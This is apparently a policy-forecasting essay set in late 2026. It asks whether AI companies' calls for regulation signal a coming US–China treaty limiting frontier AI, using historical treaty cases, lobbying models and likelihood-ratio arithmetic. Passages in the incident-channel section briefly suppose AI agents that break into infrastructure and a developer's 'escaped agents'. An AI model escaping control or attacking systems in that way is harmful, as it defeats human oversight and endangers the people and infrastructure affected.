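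OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI surpasses people has the same weakness as Basel II, because developers would calculate the main measure themselves. If the first limit were higher than they expected to reach anyway, they could all endorse it and comply without slowing down.

A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of any binding AI agreement separately from the chance of one that would make developers change their plans. Company support for a rule without numerical limits may raise the first estimate, because governments find such rules easy to sign. That support should raise the second estimate very little until the companies accept a specific limit, outside checks and a penalty for violations.

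## Splits within an industry

An industry's average position can hide disagreement among its companies. On the scale used earlier for OpenAI's statements and lobbying, the average is 0 both when no company takes a side and when half the companies want a stricter text (+2) and half want to defeat it (−2). A government that wanted a rule would probably find the divided industry easier to regulate, so disagreement among companies might predict binding rules better than their average position does.

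An industry can't easily claim that a rule is unworkable when some of its members say they could comply. Those members can also give officials technical knowledge and political support. If the rule would cost their rivals more than it costs them, they have a lasting reason to want it. But the opponents still have money and political allies. Almost any large industry has a dissenter, so a split helps predict a treaty only if the companies that want the rule matter to the governments that could block it.

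### When companies support rules that cost them money

Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, modelled two competing companies that offer campaign money to a policymaker. The policymaker decides how strict a climate rule will be, and the companies then compete for customers. Each point of strictness adds c₁ to the first company's cost per unit and c₂ to the second's. For each point, the first company's output changes by:

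change in output = (c₂ − 2c₁) ÷ 3

The company therefore gains only if the rule raises its cost by less than half as much as its rival's. Suppose that ten points of strictness add 4 to its cost and 10 to the rival's. The market price rises by about 4.7, which more than covers the 4, and the company sells slightly more. If its cost rose by 6 instead, the price would rise by only about 5.3. The company would lose, though less than its rival, so a small advantage over a competitor isn't enough to make a company lobby for regulation.

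The strictness that the policymaker finally chooses depends on the companies' total cost and on the difference between them:

strictness = [r − ab(c₁ + c₂)] ÷ [1 − b(g₁² + g₂²)]

Here r is the strictness the policymaker would choose without lobbying, a is the size of the market, and b is the weight the policymaker gives to campaign money. The term g₁ stands for c₂ − 2c₁, and g₂ stands for c₁ − 2c₂. The table gives three cases, using the illustrative values r = 24, a = 100 and b = 0.1.

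| | Cost per point of strictness | Strictness chosen |
|---|---|---|
| United industry | 0.7 and 0.7 | 11.1 |
| Split industry, same average cost | 0.4 and 1.0 | 13.5 |
| United industry, lower average cost | 0.5 and 0.5 | 14.7 |

The split makes the rule stricter even though the average compliance cost stays the same, so a forecaster who looked only at the average would miss this effect. But lower compliance costs for both companies make the rule stricter still, without any split. The model is therefore a reason to follow disagreement as well as the average.

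Kennard tested the lobbying part of the argument using the 2009 American bill on emissions permits, which Duke Energy and Exelon supported. She identified 8,216 American listed companies in 276 industries, and counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated the costs to a company's rivals from how many of them were in areas that relied on coal power or had coal reserves. Gaps in the data reduced her two main analyses to 2,722 and 531 companies.

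When rivals' expected costs were one standard deviation above the mean, a company was about 70 per cent more likely to support the bill. Support was rare, so this is an increase from about 0.8 per cent of companies to roughly 1.4 per cent. The coal dependence of a company's own area made little difference. Kennard describes the results as purely correlational, and they cover only companies' support for a single bill, which stalled in the Senate. A proper test of the split hypothesis would compare many proposed rules, including those that failed, and there seems to be no such study of treaties.

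### Product, nationality and supply chain

Companies that sell the same product can disagree about regulation because they make it differently. Kennard contrasts two American aluminium producers. Alcoa had long-term contracts for hydroelectric power covering nearly 70 per cent of its smelting, and it supported the 2009 bill. Noranda bought electricity for its only smelter from a utility that burned almost only coal, and it threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed.

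A rule can also create such a split after it takes effect. The utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable-energy standard that Colorado's voters approved in 2004. It then found that the standard hurt its competitors' older gas plants much more, and by 2007 it was campaigning for a stricter one. Xcel's change of position was a good sign of further regulation, but it came too late to predict the first standard.

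Nationality matters because companies that compete internationally are regulated by national governments. Genovese (2019) argues that a sector's pollution affects its view of a global climate agreement mainly when the sector is also exposed to trade, since foreign competition makes the cost harder to absorb. *Market responses to global governance* adds that a government can change its companies' positions. The article studies European companies that received free carbon permits between 2005 and 2008, and argues that such companies can profit from an international agreement if it helps keep lenient domestic rules in place. European and American CFC producers also disagreed partly because their governments had regulated aerosols differently.

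Companies' place in the supply chain can matter even more for the size of the opposition. *Supply Chain Linkages and the Extended Carbon Coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2020) covers more than 80 American coalitions on climate policy, with over 13,000 members in total. Twenty-seven of the coalitions opposed action. Most of the opposing companies and associations had no business in the industries that emit the most carbon or use the most electricity, but companies that bought from heavy emitters or sold to them were much more likely to join the opposition. Asking only aluminium smelters about a carbon price would therefore leave out the bauxite mines that supply them and the manufacturers that buy their metal.

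Kennard's work helps explain who supports a rule inside an industry, and the work of Cory and colleagues helps explain who opposes it outside. In AI, a survey of OpenAI and its direct competitors would leave out the companies that sell them chips and those that build products on downloaded models.

### The Global Climate Coalition

The Global Climate Coalition shows how a forecaster could correctly predict a treaty but be wrong about the most important country. The National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group, founded the coalition in 1989 to oppose compulsory cuts in carbon emissions. Its membership peaked at 79 companies and associations in 1991, according to *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022). On average, oil and gas made up only about 15 per cent of the members, while utilities, coal, steel and rail together made up 45 per cent.

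For years the coalition argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify binding limits, although its own scientists told it in December 1995 that the sceptics' arguments were mostly false. In July 1996 governments endorsed a scientific report that had found a "discernible human influence" on the climate. BP left the coalition that October. Fourteen months later governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required developed countries to cut their emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels.

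BP's exit therefore came before a binding treaty, and its lead time was only slightly longer than DuPont's. But governments had already agreed in Berlin in April 1995 to negotiate binding limits, so anyone following the talks would have learned little from BP's exit about the chance of a treaty.

BP's exit was a poor predictor of American participation. In July 1997, nine months after BP left, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition had worked with the resolution's two sponsors to gather support, and then joined other trade associations in a $13 million advertising campaign. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and his successor withdrew from it in March 2001.

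Most of the big oil and car companies left the coalition in the years after BP did. Shareholders and campaigners had pressed some of them to leave. But one coalition official told Brulle that many American companies thought the treaty would never be ratified, "so they turned their attention elsewhere". If he was right, some of the exits were a sign that the treaty's opponents had already won in Washington. The coalition had little left to oppose by January 2002, when it announced that it had disbanded.

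### Where the AI companies stand

The table lists what the main companies and investors wanted in early December 2026. Its last column shows who had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

| | Limits on frontier AI | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A US law with tests, power to block models and a waiting period | Signed |
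| OpenAI | Mandatory national rules and shared limits on capability | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | A US standards body, with tests that later become compulsory | Google signed |
| Microsoft | Regulation, without details | Signed |
| Meta | Each company decides for itself | Refused |
| xAI | Supports pacing, but doubts research will slow | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Nvidia | Opposes a slowdown | Did not sign |
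| Andreessen Horowitz | Light federal regulation | Not applicable |
| Leading Chinese developers | No clear public position | None signed |

**Anthropic and OpenAI** have the closest positions, but Anthropic's lobbying makes its position less certain than it appears in the table. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said the company had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft, according to Common Dreams. He said the bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong bills, and suggested testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's November essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

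**Google DeepMind** has asked for less. In July Hassabis proposed an American standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would get access to new models 30 days before release. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that if the body found major risks, the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* adds that developers would take part voluntarily at first, but would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. It also questions why foreign companies would submit to an American body. One reason is access to American customers, but that wouldn't apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

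At the end of November, Hassabis backed Burnham's statement and called for human oversight and safety standards that adapt as AI develops (凤凰网, *伯纳姆警告AI或逼近自我进化临界点，划红线称人类必须掌控AI*, 2026). He did not name a limit. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, was more emphatic but no more specific, saying in an interview quoted by Ya Libnan, "There is no path forward without regulation."

Meta argues against coordination. Zuckerberg thinks each company has reason enough to act alone, because customers will avoid agents they can't trust and companies fear liability for harm (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He said Meta was already using most of its computing power for products and not for self-improving AI. But *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also called independent evaluators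 "industry best practice" and wanted "a larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. Meta therefore disagrees with Anthropic much more about whether rules should be compulsory and how fast development should go than about whether outsiders can usefully test a model.

Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies and would lose business if they grew more slowly. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has suggested that the alarm about AI and hacking is also a sales pitch, according to Hsiao's *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (2026). He wants the United States to move as fast as it can without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Nvidia also owns the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In a five-page statement to lawmakers, Huang defended open-weight models, which anyone can download, and said the freedom to build with AI should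 not be "limited to a handful of companies" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*).

**Andreessen Horowitz**, a venture capital firm, has a similar interest in keeping the market open because it invests in many young AI companies. It was a founding donor to Leading the Future, the political network that favours light regulation. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen has said Biden administration officials told him AI would be "a game of two or three big companies" and advised him not to fund start-ups. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) repeats his account of those private meetings to cast doubt on Amodei's call for pacing.

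Positions on open-weight models don't follow the same lines, since OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed restrictions on them in July.

The Chinese developers' positions are the hardest to determine. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, don't seem to have endorsed or rejected the American companies' calls. Zhipu, another leading developer, signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. China's government has asked for a global AI organisation open to all countries, whereas Altman and Hassabis want American-led bodies. A Chinese company has little to gain from publicly departing from its government's position, so its silence is weak evidence of what it would accept.

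Companies' decisions on the EU code partly predicted this division. The four companies in the table that signed the whole code now all say they want regulation, while Meta did not sign it and has not joined them. But OpenAI signed in the same year that it asked the US government for a voluntary scheme, so its signature was a poor guide to what it wanted at home.

### Is it regulatory capture?

The most influential critic of the companies' calls for regulation is David Sacks, co-chair of Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. In October 2025, after Anthropic had backed California's SB 53, he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Last August he mocked the standards body as a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences. He predicted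 that models would wait in line for approval while China won the race (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

When Amodei and Altman called for pacing AI development in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that their companies set the pace themselves and didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. He said that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. He also thought that customers' preference for predictable models and the fear of lawsuits already gave the companies commercial reasons to be careful.

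This is a fair challenge to a company that says its own models are too dangerous. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival, so it might want a binding rule. Sacks wrote that the easiest solution was for the leaders "to agree not to build" superintelligence, but did not explain how competitors could do so safely under antitrust law. Two days later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new rules, Thomas reported.

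Sacks also objected that, although large developers could absorb the cost of complying with Amodei's November plan, the rules wouldn't work for the many small models that businesses customise. A fixed audit cost of $20 million is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 per cent for one with sales of $100 million. If the rules applied to both, the small company might well close.

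The fixed costs of regulation are a reason to exempt small developers. Hassabis would not expect start-ups or universities to take part, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has also supported thresholds that protect start-ups. An exemption would leave some risks uncovered, since people can adapt a small downloaded model for harmful purposes. It also would not help a large rival that was catching up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) names Meta as the competitor with the most to lose. But by the article's figures, Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, while Anthropic lost at least $10 billion between 2021 and 2025. Meta can afford an auditor, so fixed costs are a poor explanation of its opposition.

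Whether the leading companies would gain depends on the rule. A slow approval process could protect the models already on sale. A waiting period before a company may use a new model to build its successor would probably hurt the leading companies most, because they have the best models. Sacks himself noted these companies' claim that self-improvement was widening their lead. If that is true, Amodei is asking for a limit on one of Anthropic's main advantages.

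Some people who want much stricter rules also worry about regulatory capture. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators can't reliably judge how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reported. Their concern differs from that of Sacks, for whom capture would mean rules that keep competitors out.

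### Comparison with the earlier splits

The AI industry resembles the CFC industry of 1986 in that a leading American producer accepted limits that would also have bound foreign producers who had not asked for them. The split among AI companies also has some of the usual advantages. Governments can learn how to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Meta would struggle to argue that outside evaluation is unworkable, since it already uses outside evaluators.

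The U.S. government pressed for deeper cuts in CFCs than DuPont wanted, whereas Trump has rejected international regulation of AI. His advisers can also point to large American companies that agree with him, including Nvidia and Meta. Like the companies that stayed in the Global Climate Coalition, these two need to persuade only Washington. Chinese developers show no visible split, so Beijing gains no new domestic ally for a treaty.

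The leaders also lack the cost advantage that Kennard's model requires. A ceiling on capability would bind Anthropic and OpenAI first, and neither has an obvious way to comply for less than half of what a rival would pay. Their support is therefore more likely to come from fear of an accident, of each other or of harsher laws than from a plan to win customers. Those fears may be sincere, but support based on them can weaken quickly if they pass. Taken alone, the split should somewhat raise a forecaster's odds of an American law but barely raise her odds of a treaty with China.

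Export controls fit the model much better, because they would hurt Nvidia and Chinese developers a great deal and American developers very little. Anthropic and OpenAI both support the three bills now before Congress, one of which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The Business Times reported that lawmakers are negotiating to add the three bills to a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. If the split in the AI industry produces a binding rule soon, it will probably come from one of these bills, and China would have no part in writing it.

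## Conditions for renewed support and the shifts to watch

Industries have supported both agreements that worked and ones that failed, and states have concluded several treaties despite an industry's objections. The table compares the cases. Lead time is the time between the industry's main change of position and the adoption of the text. The fourth column gives the position of the industry's home state or, for shipping and plastics, of the governments that did most to stop the text.

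| Agreement | Industry's stance before the text | Lead time | Key government's stance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | DuPont accepted a limit | 355 days | US wanted deeper cuts | Strong |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | Supported, and offered wider inspections | 15 months from the offer, 14 years from first support | US in favour | Strong |
| Kimberley Process, 2003 | De Beers supported | Under 3 years | South Africa in favour | Weak |
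| Airline credits (CORSIA), 2016 | Airlines asked for it | Up to 4 years | US in favour | Weak |
| Basel II, 2004 | Large banks campaigned for its main method | Unclear | Bank supervisors in favour | Weak |
| Shipping framework, 2025 | Main associations supported | No adoption | US opposed | None so far |
| Plastics treaty | Large buyers supported | No text after 4 years | Oil-producing states opposed | None so far |
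| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Split | 14 months from BP's exit | US Senate opposed | Treaty without the US |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Opposed | None | US never ratified | Mixed, without the US |
| Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | Opposed | None | US opposed | Weak on grain, without the US |
| Basel waste ban, 1995 | Opposed | None | US stayed out | In force after 24 years, without the US |
| Biological weapons protocol, 2001 | Opposed routine visits | None | US opposed | None |
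| Nuclear safeguards, 1971 | Accepted limited inspections | Came after the treaty | West Germany and Japan wanted limits | Weak until the 1990s |

A likelihood ratio calculated from these cases is a weak estimate because it depends heavily on how one case is scored. The calculation excludes nuclear safeguards, where the companies took their position after states had finished the treaty, and counts only strong agreements that include the key government as successes. Both successes had industry support, as did five of the ten other cases, so the ratio is 100 per cent divided by 50 per cent, or 2. If the tobacco convention also counts as a success, the ratio falls to about 1.2.

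A worse problem is that the industry supported the agreement in all five cases where the key government was in favour. A forecaster who already knows the government's position therefore can't use these cases to estimate what industry support adds, which is the ratio she needs. The cases also weren't a random sample, and the list probably leaves out industries that endorsed treaties that were never negotiated.

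A few cases can still refute a general claim. The shipping framework shows that industry support for a finished text isn't enough, and the tobacco convention shows that states can conclude a treaty without it. Lead times ranged from under a year to 14 years, so there is no standard interval to apply to OpenAI.

### Six conditions for company support

A company has a financial reason to back a treaty when it expects to earn more with the treaty than without it. Five conditions affect that comparison for a frontier AI company: the threat of a domestic law, the size of its lead, the security of its secrets, the treatment of its rivals and the fear of an accident. A sixth condition, a government willing to negotiate, determines whether the company's support could achieve anything.

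**The threat of a domestic law** is growing. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. They take control in January, though Trump could still veto a bill. If a strict law passed, American companies would have a stronger reason to want a treaty, because they would already be paying for compliance and would want Chinese competitors to pay too. Companies might therefore not show serious interest in a treaty until after Congress acts.

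**Whether the lead is large enough to give some up** is harder to judge. An analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It argues that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't benefit from the leaders' work. Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones (distillation), buy specialised training data after the price has dropped, and copy methods that others have already shown to work.

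The larger figure comes mostly from computing power. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks the Chinese companies close half of that gap through distillation.

If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown would slow China as well:

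remaining lead = current lead − length of slowdown × (1 − d)

Here d is the share of the American delay that carries over to Chinese developers. With a seven-month lead and a six-month slowdown, the lead shrinks to one month if d is 0 and to four if d is 0.5, and stays at seven if d is 1. ChinaTalk expects d to be high if American companies keep developing models but release them later, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. Limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the lead more, though probably not to zero.

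These estimates could go out of date quickly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. Distillers may find a way round these defences. If they don't, the American lead should grow, but d would fall, because Chinese developers would be relying more on their own work.

A comfortable lead would make it easier for OpenAI or Anthropic to support an American law, but it would weaken their case for a treaty. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate without an agreement with China. A single company has much less time to spare than the country does. The Business Times reported that Amodei called his six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national law would deal with that problem by delaying his American rivals too.

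**Verification that protects secrets** doesn't yet exist. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that the science of verification is at an early stage and it isn't clear what is technically possible. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) evidently agree, since they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools. Martin and Kelly are more confident in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that outsiders can verify and audit limits on development.

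Even a good method would need staff to apply it. The American government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV.

**Rivals must be bound too**, and most of the important ones have not agreed to anything. Meta and Nvidia oppose a coordinated slowdown. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September appeal as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks Beijing's position may change if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China's tone was warmer in November, when Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But a state newspaper's report of a general principle is weak evidence of which limits China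 would accept.

**A serious incident** can quickly change a company's position on regulation, and there have been several this year. Burnham said November brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. On 30 November Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. Experts said the attack would take too much computing power to be practical, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group, Ya Libnan reported.

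Such events have helped move Anthropic, OpenAI and the British government, but they haven't changed Trump's opposition to international regulation. An incident that harmed both the United States and China might have more effect on him. But it might also make a treaty less likely if each government suspected the other of an attack.

### The incident channel and a bargain with China

The two governments have started to deal with that danger. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "SI". The channel doesn't limit what developers may build. It could help if, for example, an American company's AI agents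 broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

The details were still missing when Trump and Xi met again in November. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would answer at each end. If the definition required governments to report a developer's escaped agents, companies would have to tell their governments about accidents promptly, which would be a small step towards verification.

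Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, told the newspaper that Trump feels free to hold such talks because he is confident that America is ahead. But Chan said an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". **A government willing to negotiate** a binding limit is therefore the condition furthest from being met, though Trump and Xi are talking. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

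A bargain would need to offer China something. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that Beijing will not sign a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development, and they call the exchange "trade throttling for pacing". Washington would have to be willing to give up the threat.

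American policy on chips doesn't yet look like preparation for such a trade. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The best chip that China can buy under licence is still the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. The US Treasury secretary said that Chinese orders for it had been few, so offering more would probably gain the US little. According to CNA, Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell China its better Blackwell chips after newer models overtake them, perhaps in two or three years. He didn't ask for limits on AI in return.

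OpenAI and Anthropic support the export controls that a bargain would probably loosen. If either company said which controls it would trade for verified limits, its support for a treaty would be much easier to believe, because it would be giving up a commercial advantage.

### What the companies have not endorsed

The gaps in the companies' requests are easier to see next to a full treaty proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such proposal, and would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

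Their agreement would forbid anyone to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for anything between 10²² and 10²⁴, and could train models below that range freely. These limits are very strict. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed ceiling. DeepSeek's R1, which is nearly two years old, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the ceiling.

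Better algorithms would gradually make this ceiling ineffective, since they reduce the operations needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research that advances towards superintelligence, having inspectors interview researchers, and protecting whistleblowers.

| | Scher and colleagues | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
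| Training | No new model above 10²⁴ operations | No figure, and OpenAI's limits would rise over time |
| Research | Ban on work towards superintelligence | Anthropic wants a 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build the next |
| Chips | Find existing chips, track new ones, and monitor any group larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) | Anthropic backs a bill to track chips sold abroad |
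| Inspection | Continuing physical access to chips, plus each side's own intelligence | Evaluators inside the companies |
| Who decides | A council led by the United States and China | American authorities or an American-led forum |
| Penalties | Sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of a project | American power to block a model |
| American lead | Given up | Protected by export controls |

Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would give up the American lead, put sensitive information at risk and impose costs on industry, and they say the political will for it doesn't exist. A company can sincerely want a treaty and still reject a halt lasting decades, so refusing to endorse this plan isn't evidence of bad faith. Amodei has openly called stopping AI undesirable.

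But even a mild treaty would need provisions in most of these rows. The companies' requests are closest to the proposal on chips and testing, and furthest from it on who decides. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), the plans that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis published in July all included independent testing and a body led by the United States. None of these companies has endorsed an institution in which China would have an equal say over their work.

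Scher and colleagues propose reaching their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. OpenAI or Anthropic could support an early stage, such as an international count of AI chips, without committing to a halt. Support for a single measure that specifies a number or names an inspector would be more useful to a forecaster than another appeal for global cooperation.

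### Eight shifts to watch

To put numbers on the shifts, suppose a forecaster is predicting a binding agreement, adopted by the end of 2030, that limits frontier AI development and includes both the United States and China. The ratios in the last column are illustrative guesses informed by the earlier cases, and each applies only if governments have not already announced the same news.

| Shift | Where to look | What would count | Chance of a treaty (ratio) |
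|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of a named treaty text | Company statements and submissions to negotiators | Support for a draft with a limit, inspections and a penalty | Up (5) |
| Acceptance of foreign inspectors | Company policies and reports of trial inspections | Written consent for an international team to test unreleased models | Up (4) |
| Parallel statements by Chinese developers | Announcements from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and Chinese state media | Support for a limit or inspection that an American rival has also accepted | Up (4) |
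| A concession on chips | Anthropic's and OpenAI's essays, testimony and letters | Willingness to relax named export controls in return for verified limits | Up (3) |
| Support from a lagging company or a chip maker | Statements by Meta, xAI or Nvidia | Support for compulsory limits on development | Up (2) |
| Lobbying that matches statements | US quarterly lobbying reports, with letters to officials | A treaty listed as a subject, and a letter that supports it | Up (2) |
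| Retreat after a rival's release | Release dates and changes to safety policies | A shorter waiting period or less access for evaluators within weeks of the release | Slightly down (0.7) |
| A voluntary substitute | Industry accords and trade associations' letters | An argument that a pledge makes binding rules unnecessary | Down (0.5) |

Endorsing a text would justify a ratio of 5 if, for example, a leading company did so in half the worlds where a treaty is coming and in a tenth of those where it isn't. Such an endorsement should be rare without a treaty in prospect, because the company could not later claim that it meant something milder. But the shipping associations endorsed a finished text that still failed, so a much higher ratio would be hard to defend. This signal may take a long time to appear, because there is no draft treaty to endorse.

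The nearest substitutes for a treaty will be two British initiatives. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, according to the Prime Minister's Office, and Burnham hopes his compact will follow in 2027. Because neither is a treaty, a forecaster should give a company's support for them a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1, unless the company also accepts a specific limit or inspection.

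Accepting foreign inspectors should get a high ratio because it exposes a company's secrets even if no rival does the same. Chemical companies tried out inspections at their own plants before the chemical weapons treaty, whereas drug companies refused routine visits and the biological weapons protocol failed. Differences between the technologies partly explain these outcomes, so a ratio of 4 seems safer than 5.

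A Chinese developer is unlikely to contradict its government in public, so if DeepSeek supported inspections, that would suggest Beijing was at least willing to let the idea circulate. DeepSeek's support would be much less informative if the foreign ministry had already endorsed inspections.

Meta's support would remove one of Washington's best arguments that the industry is divided. But Meta might join because a rule had become too mild to hurt it, or because it expected an American law, so the ratio is lower. Nvidia's position may be less settled than it was. The Straits Times reported that Jensen Huang, who opposed a slowdown, resigned in November. His successor will have to decide whether to keep fighting export controls and limits on AI.

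The next lobbying reports, covering October to December, are due on 20 January. An entry on a treaty would count only if a letter or testimony also showed which side the company took.

A company's retreat from safety commitments is hard to interpret. A company that shortens its safety tests after a rival's release may have lost interest in limits, or it may have shown once again that voluntary restraint doesn't last, which is an argument for binding rules. Anthropic loosened its own pause pledge in February and by June was asking for compulsory tests. A voluntary substitute for a treaty is a clearer sign that a treaty is less likely, because it gives governments a way to act without one.

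### Working the update

If the forecaster starts with a probability of 10 per cent, the odds are 1 to 9. An observation with a ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18 per cent. A ratio of 5 raises them to 5 to 9, or about 36 per cent. The table also includes a lower starting probability.

| Ratio | Starting from 10% | Starting from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% |
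| 0.7 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 18% | 4% |
| 5 | 36% | 9% |

Someone who shares Chan's view of an AI arms-control treaty might start with a probability nearer 2 per cent. Even the best single signal in the list would then leave a treaty unlikely. So two forecasters can agree on what a company's move means and still disagree widely about how likely a treaty is.

A company's failure to endorse a text is also evidence about whether a treaty is coming. If the company would endorse with probability 0.5 when a treaty is coming and 0.1 when it isn't, the probabilities of no endorsement are 0.5 and 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers a 10 per cent chance of a treaty to about 6 per cent. These probabilities must refer to a stated period, because a month without an endorsement means almost nothing, but having none by late 2029, with a year left, would mean a lot.

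The easiest mistake is to count one change several times. Suppose Anthropic endorses a draft treaty, OpenAI follows the next day, and Anthropic's lobbying report lists the treaty three months later. Multiplying their likelihood ratios of 5, 5 and 2 as if they were independent gives 50, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 85. But OpenAI was much more likely to endorse the draft once Anthropic had, and a company that has just endorsed a treaty will usually lobby on it. After the first endorsement, the ratio might be 1.3 for the second and 1.2 for the filing. The combined ratio is then 7.8, which raises the probability to 46 per cent.

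The order of events matters for the same reason. If Washington and Beijing announced treaty talks, the forecaster should raise her estimate sharply. An endorsement from Anthropic a week later might deserve a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, while a refusal by OpenAI to admit the inspectors would deserve much more attention.
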